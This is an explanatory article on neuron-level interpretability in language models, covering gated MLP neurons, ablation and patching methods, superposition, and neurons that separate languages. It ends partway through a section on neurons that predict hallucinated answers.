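# Neuron-level analysis in language models: finding neurons that separate groups of prompts and tracing what they do downstream

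## What a neuron in a language model is and what can be measured about it

A neuron in a language model is one unit of the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. At every position in a text, a neuron produces one number, its activation, which scales a fixed vector that then enters the rest of the computation. Neuron-level analysis is the study of neurons, singly or in small groups. Researchers look for neurons whose activations differ between two groups of prompts, such as French text and English text, measure the difference, trace its effect through the later layers to the output, and try to explain what each neuron does.

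Neuron-level analysis is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers pursue it partly for oversight. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that traces of a model's internal computation may reveal reasoning steps the model never puts into words. Anyone with the model's weights can easily compute every activation. Working out what a neuron is for is much harder, and researchers disagree about how often a neuron has a clear function.

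### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. Starting from the embedding, the model keeps a running sum of vectors at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream, and much of the later work on neurons uses this description.

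The model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one position to another, and an MLP block, which works on a single position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add a vector back to it. If $r^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the vectors from the attention block and the MLP, then

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

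Layers only add to the stream, so a vector from layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless some layer in between adds its negative. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an "unembedding" vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by this vector entry by entry and adds up the products (a dot product). The result is the token's logit, its raw score as the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

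The model also rescales the stream before each block and again before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues (2021) left this normalisation out of their analysis on the grounds that, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Most quick calculations about neurons also leave it out.

### The MLP, plain and gated

The plain MLP of older models such as GPT-2 has two weight matrices. Leaving out bias terms, and writing $x$ for the normalised residual stream at one position,

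$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\,h.$$

The function $\phi$ acts on each entry of the vector separately. It may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smoother curve of roughly the same shape.

Most recent open models have a gated MLP instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first half of the layer with a product of two terms. The version that caught on, SwiGLU, is

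$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) * (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,h = \sum_i h_i\, w_i .$$

Here $*$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. $\text{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is large and negative. The three matrices are usually called the gate, up and down projections, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

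Shazeer compared the designs at equal size by cutting the number of hidden units by a third to offset the extra matrix. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model had a log-perplexity (a measure of text-prediction error, where lower is better) of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. He offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that adopted the design.

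In either kind of MLP, a neuron is one entry $h_i$ of the hidden vector. Its activation is the value of $h_i$ after the nonlinearity (and, in a gated layer, the multiplication) but before the down-projection. The neuron's output vector, $w_i$, is the $i$-th column of the down-projection and is fixed after training. The neuron adds $h_i w_i$ to the MLP's output at each token, so only the size and sign of its contribution vary.

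Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. A 100-token prompt therefore produces about 46 million activations. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and the contributions of many neurons overlap in the layer's summed output.

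### Two poles

A plain ReLU neuron is either off or positive. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, because its activation is a product and the second factor can have either sign. Some values worked out from the formula:

| Gate input | Up input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −8 | 2 | −0.005 |

With the gate open, the sign of the up input decides whether the neuron adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it. These are the neuron's two poles. In the middle rows, the effect is smaller and the signs swap, because SiLU dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports neurons for which it is clearly wrong to treat SiLU as essentially ReLU, as people often do. Performance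 fell when researchers suppressed SiLU's large positive values in trained SwiGLU models, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), although models trained from the start with a gate that falls back to zero could do without those values at the scales tested.

The poles can have different effects. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate responds to "the next token is a verb", while its up weights and output vector both point in the direction that represents the word "review". When a verb is likely, the activation is positive if the stream already leans towards "review" and negative if it leans away, so the neuron pushes the stream further in whichever direction it already leans.

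Which pole of a gated neuron counts as positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both its up weights and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore often label each pole separately. For example, Arora and colleagues write L23/N8079- for the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23. The two poles can also cancel in an average. A neuron with an activation of +6 on half of a set of prompts and −6 on the other half has a mean of zero, the same as a neuron that never fires.

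### Why the neuron basis is privileged

Writing a vector as a list of numbers requires choosing a set of axes, called a basis. For the residual stream, that choice is arbitrary in principle. Every block takes in the stream through one matrix and adds to it through another, so one could rotate the stream and apply the matching rotation to all those matrices. Coordinate 17 of the stream would then hold different numbers, but the model would compute the same function. The MLP's output is a vector in the same space, so its coordinates are arbitrary too.

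Rotating the hidden layer of an MLP before the nonlinearity and rotating it back afterwards changes what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The entrywise product in a gated MLP has the same effect.

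Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a basis privileged, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. They argue that a privileged basis creates some pressure for meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons, and that it makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, though there may be no answer. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the privileged basis is also why small sets of neurons account for a model's behaviour better than equally small sets of MLP output coordinates do.

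In practice, the axes of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary, contrary to the theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions, and found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should spread out over all coordinates. They tested this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are and equals 3 for a bell curve. The stream's kurtosis was far from 3, but became almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They then trained models with random rotations built in between the stream and the layers. The extreme coordinates vanished from the stream and the models performed essentially as well as before, which suggests that these coordinates are a side effect of training. They tentatively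 attribute them to Adam, the standard optimisation algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight. Single coordinates of the stream do therefore sometimes stand out, but the architecture gives no reason to expect them to mean anything.

### Four questions about one neuron

People ask four different questions about a neuron: which inputs it fires on, how its activations are distributed, what it changes downstream, and what its function is. A fair number of disputes in this area come from answering one of these questions and treating the next as settled.

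The usual way to find where a neuron fires is to run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages with the strongest activations. The resulting list is easy to read but can mislead. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues saw many neurons with a large weight on one property of the input and small weights on a few others. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the main property, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of properties. They note that earlier work had found the same pattern in language models.

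One also wants the whole distribution of a neuron's activations: the mean, the spread, how often the neuron is close to zero, how heavy the tails are, and how all of this differs between groups of prompts. A neuron whose activations differ reliably between two or more groups is a discriminative neuron. Testing for a reliable difference requires care because Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. A test that wrongly flags 1 neuron in 100 would flag more than 4,500 of them even if none were related to the distinction.

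Even when a neuron's activations cleanly separate two groups of prompts, they don't show what the neuron does to the output. Two neurons can have identical activations on every input but opposite output vectors, so that their effects cancel. In 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction a neuron responds to with the direction it adds. The two tend to agree in the early and middle layers, so the neuron strengthens what it detects, but they tend to be opposite in the last layers, where the neuron removes it. Someone who knew only that a late neuron fires on text about reviews could easily guess the sign of its effect wrong.

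The simplest downstream effect of a neuron is its direct contribution to a logit, which is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its output vector with the token's unembedding vector. For example, if a neuron has activation 3 at the last position of a prompt and that dot product is 0.2 for the token "Paris", the neuron adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the logit of "Paris". This is because the neuron adds 3 times its output vector to the residual stream, and the logit is the dot product of the stream with the unembedding vector. The addition multiplies the probability of "Paris", relative to any token whose logit the neuron doesn't change, by about 1.8 ($e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$). At activation −3, the neuron would subtract 0.6 from the logit.

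The figure of 0.6 ignores the final normalisation. If the normalisation divides the stream by 2 on this prompt, the contribution is 0.3. A logit also matters only relative to the other logits, so a neuron that added 0.6 to every token's logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. The neuron's output also feeds into later layers. If it causes a later neuron to lower the "Paris" logit by 0.5, the first neuron has a direct effect of 0.6 and a total effect of 0.1.

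### Intervening on a neuron

Dot products between weights cover the direct path. To measure the total effect, researchers change the activation, let the rest of the model run, and compare the outputs. There are a few standard ways to do it:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some dataset.
- Activation patching replaces it with the value that the same neuron had in a run on another prompt.
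- Steering multiplies it by a chosen factor, or shifts it by a chosen amount, with the aim of changing what the model produces.

For the neuron above, suppose that its average activation is 2 and that it had an activation of −1 on some other prompt. Along the direct path, and again ignoring normalisation, the results are:

| Intervention | New activation | Contribution to "Paris" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
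| None | 3 | 0.6 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Patching from the other prompt | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Steering with factor 2 | 6 | 1.2 | +0.6 |

The same neuron looks three times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation because the two methods measure different things. Zero ablation measures everything the neuron adds, including any constant amount it adds on every prompt. Mean ablation measures only the effect of the difference between the neuron's activation on this prompt and its average activation. A neuron whose activation is 3 on every input would therefore show no effect under mean ablation, even though it always adds 0.6 to "Paris". The drawback of zero ablation, as Arora and colleagues note, is that the neuron may rarely take the value zero, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

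Patching is the most specific of these methods because it compares two particular prompts, and its result depends heavily on which second prompt the researcher picks. Steering by multiplication has little effect on a neuron whose activation is near zero, so testing what that neuron could do requires adding a value to its activation instead. Running the model again for each of several hundred thousand neurons is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first and intervene only on the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

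These measurements don't establish the neuron's function, because a function is a claim about all inputs. A neuron that adds 0.6 to "Paris" on one prompt could be a neuron for capital cities, for France, or for words that begin with P. These descriptions imply different behavior on other prompts, so only tests on those prompts can distinguish them. There may also be no short description that fits.

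### Polysemanticity, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote that monosemantic neurons seemed rare in large language models, but other researchers have since disputed this.

Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. They admit they have no satisfactory definition, but they use the term for a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular.

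One of their toy networks shows how it works with very few parts. They trained small networks to squeeze ten features through five ReLU neurons and reconstruct them on the other side, and varied how often each feature was present. When every feature was present at least half the time, each neuron held one feature and the network dropped the other five. When features were present between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features kept a neuron each, and the next three shared the remaining two neurons in a kind of binary code. Call the three features A, B and C, and the two neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$:

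| Feature present | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

$h_1$ alone is ambiguous because it fires for both A and C, which may have nothing in common. The pair is unambiguous as long as only one feature is present. A later neuron can recover A as $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ and C as $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. The code fails when A and B occur together, because both neurons then have activation 1, the same as for C. Representing a third feature is worth this error if the error is rare. For example, if A and B each occur independently on 1 input in 100, they occur together on 1 in 10,000.

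In a larger experiment, the toy network had 40 neurons and had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. All its neurons were monosemantic when every feature was always present, and all were highly polysemantic when each feature appeared on 1 input in 1,000. At frequencies in between, the network had both kinds. This is good evidence that superposition can happen and that it would produce polysemantic neurons, but much weaker evidence about any particular language model. *Toy Models of Superposition* itself calls it very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

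If features do lie along overlapping directions, the natural response is to look for the directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an account of this approach applied to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces it to the toy models together with the growing difficulty of understanding polysemantic neurons. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units out of a much larger learned set. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

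$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU and $f$ has many more entries than $x$, nearly all of them zero. A second matrix turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$. In the two-neuron example, an ideal SAE would have three units, one each for A, B and C.

An SAE requires extra training, and its reconstruction is never perfect. The part it misses is left as an error term with no interpretation, which is one reason Arora and colleagues give for going back to neurons. Neurons leave no error term, because in a model like Llama the sum of $h_i w_i$ over all the neurons in a layer is exactly what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

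## Finding neurons that respond to one language

The first well-known discriminative unit in a language model separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text in order and keeps updating one hidden state. This network's 4,096 units were entries in that state rather than MLP neurons. When the researchers trained classifiers on these units to label reviews as positive or negative, they noticed that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit correctly labelled 92.30 per cent of film reviews from IMDB, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

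They then fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. The model wrote positive reviews at +1 and negative reviews at −1, though the negative ones sometimes contained a positive sentence. So the unit both separated two groups of texts and influenced the output. Researchers have since found many neurons that separate texts by language, but it has been harder to show that models rely on them.

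### Sparse probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is French, from a model's activations. A linear probe on one MLP layer computes

$$b + \sum_i c_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and the coefficients $c_i$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples. If the result is positive, the probe's answer is "French". An accurate probe with thousands of non-zero coefficients shows that the layer contains the information but gives little idea of where it is. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore used k-sparse probes, which have at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. With $k = 1$, the probe is a single neuron and a threshold.

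Choosing the $k$ neurons is hard because even a layer of Pythia 70M, the smallest model in the paper, has 2,048 neurons, which gives about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. The simplest shortcut is to rank the neurons by the difference between their average activations on the two groups of texts, keep the top $k$, and retrain the probe on those. Another shortcut, adaptive thresholding, starts with many neurons, then repeatedly drops those with the smallest coefficients and retrains the probe. The paper also tests an exact search that, given enough time, can prove it has found the best set for its classifier, but the search was stopped after a minute.

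They ran these probes on more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored the probes on held-out text with F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds) into a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over all models and properties, using the best layer for each, the scores were:

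| Neurons chosen by | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

Going from eight neurons to one lowers the exact search's score by about 7 points, so a single neuron usually achieves most of what a small set does. Choosing neurons by the difference in averages works almost as well as the exact search and takes 0.3 seconds instead of 53. But eight random neurons reach 0.755, so a moderately good score is weak evidence that a neuron is specifically related to the property.

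For some properties, no single neuron worked well. Telling true factual statements from false ones with 90 per cent accuracy took about 1,024 neurons. When a few neurons work much better than one, there are several possible reasons. A probe for athletes might need five neurons because "athlete" is in superposition, or because the model has separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on.

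### The French neuron

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used European Parliament proceedings in nine languages and averaged each neuron's activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens. An average can't distinguish a neuron that fires on all French text from one that fires only on French nouns. So, after finding the best neurons, the paper recorded their activation at every token and found neurons that were active almost only in French. The passages all have a similar style and subject matter, and the paper acknowledges that a probe could pick up on those instead of the language.

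Setting the French neuron to zero at every token shows how much that neuron affects the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. In Pythia 70M, which has 12,288 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent, a large effect for one neuron, and barely changed the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has 524,288 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The larger model may process French with more specialised neurons, or other neurons may carry the same information. Testing one neuron at a time doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

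Such a neuron could plausibly help later layers interpret ambiguous tokens. "Die" is a common article in German and a verb in English, so its meaning depends on the language of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron for code in Pythia 1B. It fires on the keyword "return" only in Go programs, although many programming languages have that keyword.

They describe the French neuron as apparently monosemantic but don't claim to have proved it. It also fires on French names in text that isn't French, so "French text" doesn't quite describe what it responds to. It could also respond to something so rare that no random sample would contain it.

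### Word pairs spread over many neurons

The same probes gave very different results in the early layers. For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on the term but not on other pairs that contain one of its two words. They found many neurons that separated the examples almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text, these neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word combinations.

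For example, one neuron in layer 1 of Pythia 70M responds to the end of "prime factors". In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". The probe did not reveal this response to German, and a label based only on the top 20 examples would have left out "prime factors".

A group of such neurons can still identify one term. They found three neurons whose summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. A simplified version with made-up activations shows how this works:

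| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| living room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| credit card | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron is ambiguous on its own, but a threshold of 2 on their sum identifies "social security". This scheme suits word pairs because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs can't occur together and look like a third, as two features can in the toy code for features A, B and C.

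This is good evidence that models spread some features over several polysemantic neurons. Superposition also requires more features than neurons, and the support for that is a plausibility argument: a large model probably recognises more people's names than it has neurons. In early layers of Pythia 1B, the best single neurons identified compound terms better than the best of an equal number of random combinations of neurons, which rules out the alternative that the information lies in arbitrary directions unrelated to neurons.

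One hypothesis is that French gets its own neuron, while "social security" doesn't, because the language of a passage matters for predicting nearly every token in it, so interference from other features would harm many predictions. Evidence about the language also accumulates rather than giving a sharp yes or no, which makes the feature harder to store in superposition.

### What the German neuron does downstream

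*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, which separates German from English with an F1 of 0.97. The researchers fixed the neuron's activation at its average on English text, so later layers no longer received its signal that the text was German. This raised the loss on German text by more than 10 per cent.

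They measured the neuron's direct effect on the logits separately from its indirect effect through later layers. For the direct effect, they ran the model normally and stored the outputs of all the later components. They then ablated the neuron in a second run and restored the stored outputs, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the logits changed. For the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact but replaced the later components' outputs with those from a run in which the neuron was ablated.

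The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. It directly raises the logits of common German tokens and has almost no effect on common English ones. Indirectly, it enables "contextual n-grams", in which some neurons in later layers recognise the start of a common German sequence of $n$ tokens and raise the logit of the token that completes it, but only when the German neuron is active. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token sequences. The researchers chose these sequences because the neuron mattered for them, mainly through its indirect effect, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how much of the model's German depends on it.

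It is also unclear what the model gains from this arrangement. Checkpoints saved during Pythia's training show that the model could complete the sequences before it depended on the German neuron for them. Its predictions hardly improved as the dependence grew. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the German neuron helps with superposition by stopping the n-gram neurons from firing on unrelated text in other languages.

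### Choosing among several languages

A probe compares one language with the rest. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score that compares many languages at once, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron and each language $k$, they measure the fraction $p_k$ of tokens on which the neuron is active. They then divide these rates by their sum, so that they add up to one, and compute the entropy:

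$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k .$$

The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the total and highest when all the rates are equal. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 40 per cent of French tokens, 4 per cent of Spanish, 4 per cent of English and 2 per cent of Chinese. These rates add up to 0.50, and dividing each by this total gives 0.8, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. The entropy is 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.13 = 0.71 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39, for four languages.

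Dividing a neuron's firing rates by their sum removes information about its overall firing rate, so a neuron with rates a hundred times smaller would have the same entropy despite being nearly always inactive. The method therefore takes the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy and also requires a high firing rate in at least one language. For LLaMA-2 70B the cut-off for this rate was 0.515, so the neuron in the example, with a top rate of 0.40, would not qualify.

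The neurons that remain are called "language-specific", which is slightly misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method also selects neurons shared by several languages, as long as the entropy is low. For example, a neuron with rates of 0.60, 0.60, 0.02 and 0.02 has an entropy of 0.84 and would count as specific to both of the first two languages.

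In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons for seven languages. The second layer had about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and each of the last four layers had more than 1,000. They also found that the model's representations of translations of the same text are most alike in the middle layers, where there are few language-specific neurons. They interpret this to mean that early layers convert each language into a shared representation and late layers convert it back into words of a particular language.

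They tested the neurons by setting them to zero and asking the model open-ended questions, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10. Some of the scores were:

| Neurons set to zero | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 |

The neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But removing the Spanish neurons damages French answers almost as much as removing the French neurons does, so it would be more accurate to say that many of these neurons serve both languages. Perplexity, another measure of prediction error, separates the languages more cleanly, but removing the French neurons still raises it for Spanish.

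They could also steer which language the model answered in. LLaMA-2 often answered in the wrong language, and only 40 per cent of its answers to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text increased this to 99 per cent. For Vietnamese, the figure rose from 60 to 97 per cent. The quality of the answers changed much less, with the Indonesian score rising from 4.16 to 4.28 and the Vietnamese score falling from 3.70 to 3.57.

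### Encoded and used information

A neuron encodes a property if its activation predicts the property. The model uses that information if changing the activation changes the output in a way that relates to the property. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that encoding and use don't always coincide. They studied two multilingual models that represent each word as a vector of 768 numbers, and called each coordinate a neuron, so their results don't directly concern MLP neurons.

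One study compared three ways of ranking coordinates by their importance for grammatical attributes such as number or tense. Two used probes, and the third used differences between average values. The third ranking did not produce the most accurate probes. But modifying the top-ranked coordinates and checking the model's predictions showed that it was better than the other two at finding coordinates the model used. The information the model encoded therefore only partly overlapped with the information it used.

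They also found that a probe's accuracy is a poor way to judge a ranking. In about half of their 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one type of probe could do better with randomly ordered coordinates than the other type did with the coordinates it had itself ranked highest. One reason was that the more accurate type tended to memorise which words had which label.

The same gap appears in actual MLP neurons in Pythia 70M. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss when ablated one at a time. Redundancy could explain some of this, since removing one of several neurons with the same information may change little. It would not so easily explain why neuron 669 encoded German well long before the model made much use of it. The neuron already had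 an F1 of 0.9 at checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German by only 0.4 per cent, compared with over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100.

Even a neuron that the model uses may not do what its label suggests. If language-specific neurons held a model's ability in a language, strengthening them might improve cross-lingual transfer, in which the model applies what it learned from English to languages with little training data. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* by replacing the neurons' activations with various aggregate values. Accuracy in those languages improved by less than 1 percentage point on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, a question-answering benchmark.

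This fits the steering results fairly well, since neurons that select French vocabulary could control the language of an answer without helping the model work out the answer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some neurons are central to cross-lingual transfer because they move the model's internal states between language-specific regions and a shared one. Many of those neurons are not language-specific, so the two results are compatible. If both are right, looking for neurons that fire on only one language is a poor way to find the ones that matter for transfer.

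### Using the whole distribution

LAPE records only whether a neuron is active. A neuron that is active on every token but ten times as strongly in French has the maximum entropy, so LAPE misses it. LAPE also misses a neuron that is never active but has a distinct negative value in English, because LAPE requires a high activity rate in at least one language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the activity rates with the full distribution of values in each language.

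For each neuron, the method builds one histogram per language and measures the overlap between each pair, $\int \min(p_k(v), p_{k'}(v))\,dv$, where $p_k(v)$ is the density of value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. For example, if English has 80, 20 and 0 per cent of its values in three bins, and French has 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3. The method then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It keeps only neurons for which the two groups are especially well separated.

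In gated models, this method and LAPE both normally measure the gate's output, $\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)$, before the model multiplies it by the up input. This output never falls below about −0.28, so a "negative" value here means that the gate is nearly closed, not that the neuron's full activation after the multiplication is negative.

The experiments used seven languages, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and replaced each selected neuron's gate output with its average over the other languages. Per neuron, replacing the newly selected neurons did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language on Wikipedia text as replacing LAPE's. The difference was clearest in English, where LAPE's neurons had no measurable effect, while the new ones raised the loss by 1.47 nats per token, which amounts to dividing the probability of the correct token by about four. Between 63 and 72 per cent of the new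 English neurons had a negative average on English text. This suggests that researchers found few English neurons in earlier work partly because of how they counted them.

Chinese was an exception. Removing the neurons assigned to Chinese alone did almost nothing, but removing 232 neurons assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Tang and colleagues had also found that about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

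Because the method selects neurons with widely separated distributions, replacing their values moves them a long way, which might harm any model. To check this, the researchers moved random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The average loss on the target language rose by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. Removing a language's neurons also lowered accuracy in that language by 4.9 points on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test on which Llama 3.1 8B scored 47 per cent, and left accuracy in the other languages almost unchanged. So performance on a task can depend on these neurons even if, as Mondal and colleagues found, strengthening such neurons doesn't improve it.

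The English neurons also had different effects in steering depending on the sign of their average on English text. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language:

| English neurons used for steering | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by LAPE | 1% | 97% |
| Positive average on English | 15% | 96% |
| Negative average on English | 75% | 71% |

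The paper describes the neurons with negative averages as a distinct circuit for switching away from English, but some of them may be more simply described as neurons for text that isn't English. A neuron whose gate is closed in English and open in the other six languages counts as an English neuron only because the method assigns it to the smaller group. If it is instead a neuron for text that isn't English, it is unsurprising that opening its gate moves the model out of English.

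The researchers also applied both methods to the complete activation, after multiplication by the up input. These values are positive about half the time in every language, so activity rates contain little information about the language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 22.8 to 3.9 for LAPE and from 273.7 to 97.2 for the distribution method.

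## Finding neurons that separate hallucinated from correct answers

A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is false. Finding neurons that distinguish hallucinations from correct answers is harder than finding neurons for French, because the two kinds of answer can look alike. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally ordinary replies to a question about the capital of Australia. Even so, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen et al., 2025) reports that a classifier can often tell hallucinations from correct answers using less than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons. The paper calls these H-neurons and argues that they also make a model too willing to go along with its user. Later studies have reproduced the prediction of hallucinations on similar questions but found little evidence that these neurons cause them.

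### Choosing the H-neurons

The researchers took questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and sampled ten answers to each from the model. They kept a question only if all ten answers were correct, or if all ten were wrong and none was a refusal such as "I don't know". They collected 1,000 examples of each kind. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as "Sydney" in "The answer is Sydney".

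This filter removes occasional slips, but it also means the correct and wrong answers belong to different questions. The questions a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure things. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could therefore separate the two groups without helping to produce false answers. The researchers discarded the questions with mixed results, which would have let them compare correct and wrong answers to the same question.

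For each token, they measured how large each neuron's contribution was relative to the output of its whole MLP layer. In the notation used earlier, where $h_i$ is the activation and $w_i$ the output vector,

$$c_i = \frac{\lVert h_i w_i \rVert}{\lVert \sum_j h_j w_j \rVert}.$$

For example, if a neuron has an activation of −3 and an output vector of length 0.5, and the layer's output has length 30, the neuron's contribution is |−3| × 0.5 / 30 = 0.05. An activation of +3 would give the same result, so this measure ignores which pole is active. Because neurons partly cancel each other, their contributions can add up to more than 1, so a contribution isn't quite a share of the output.

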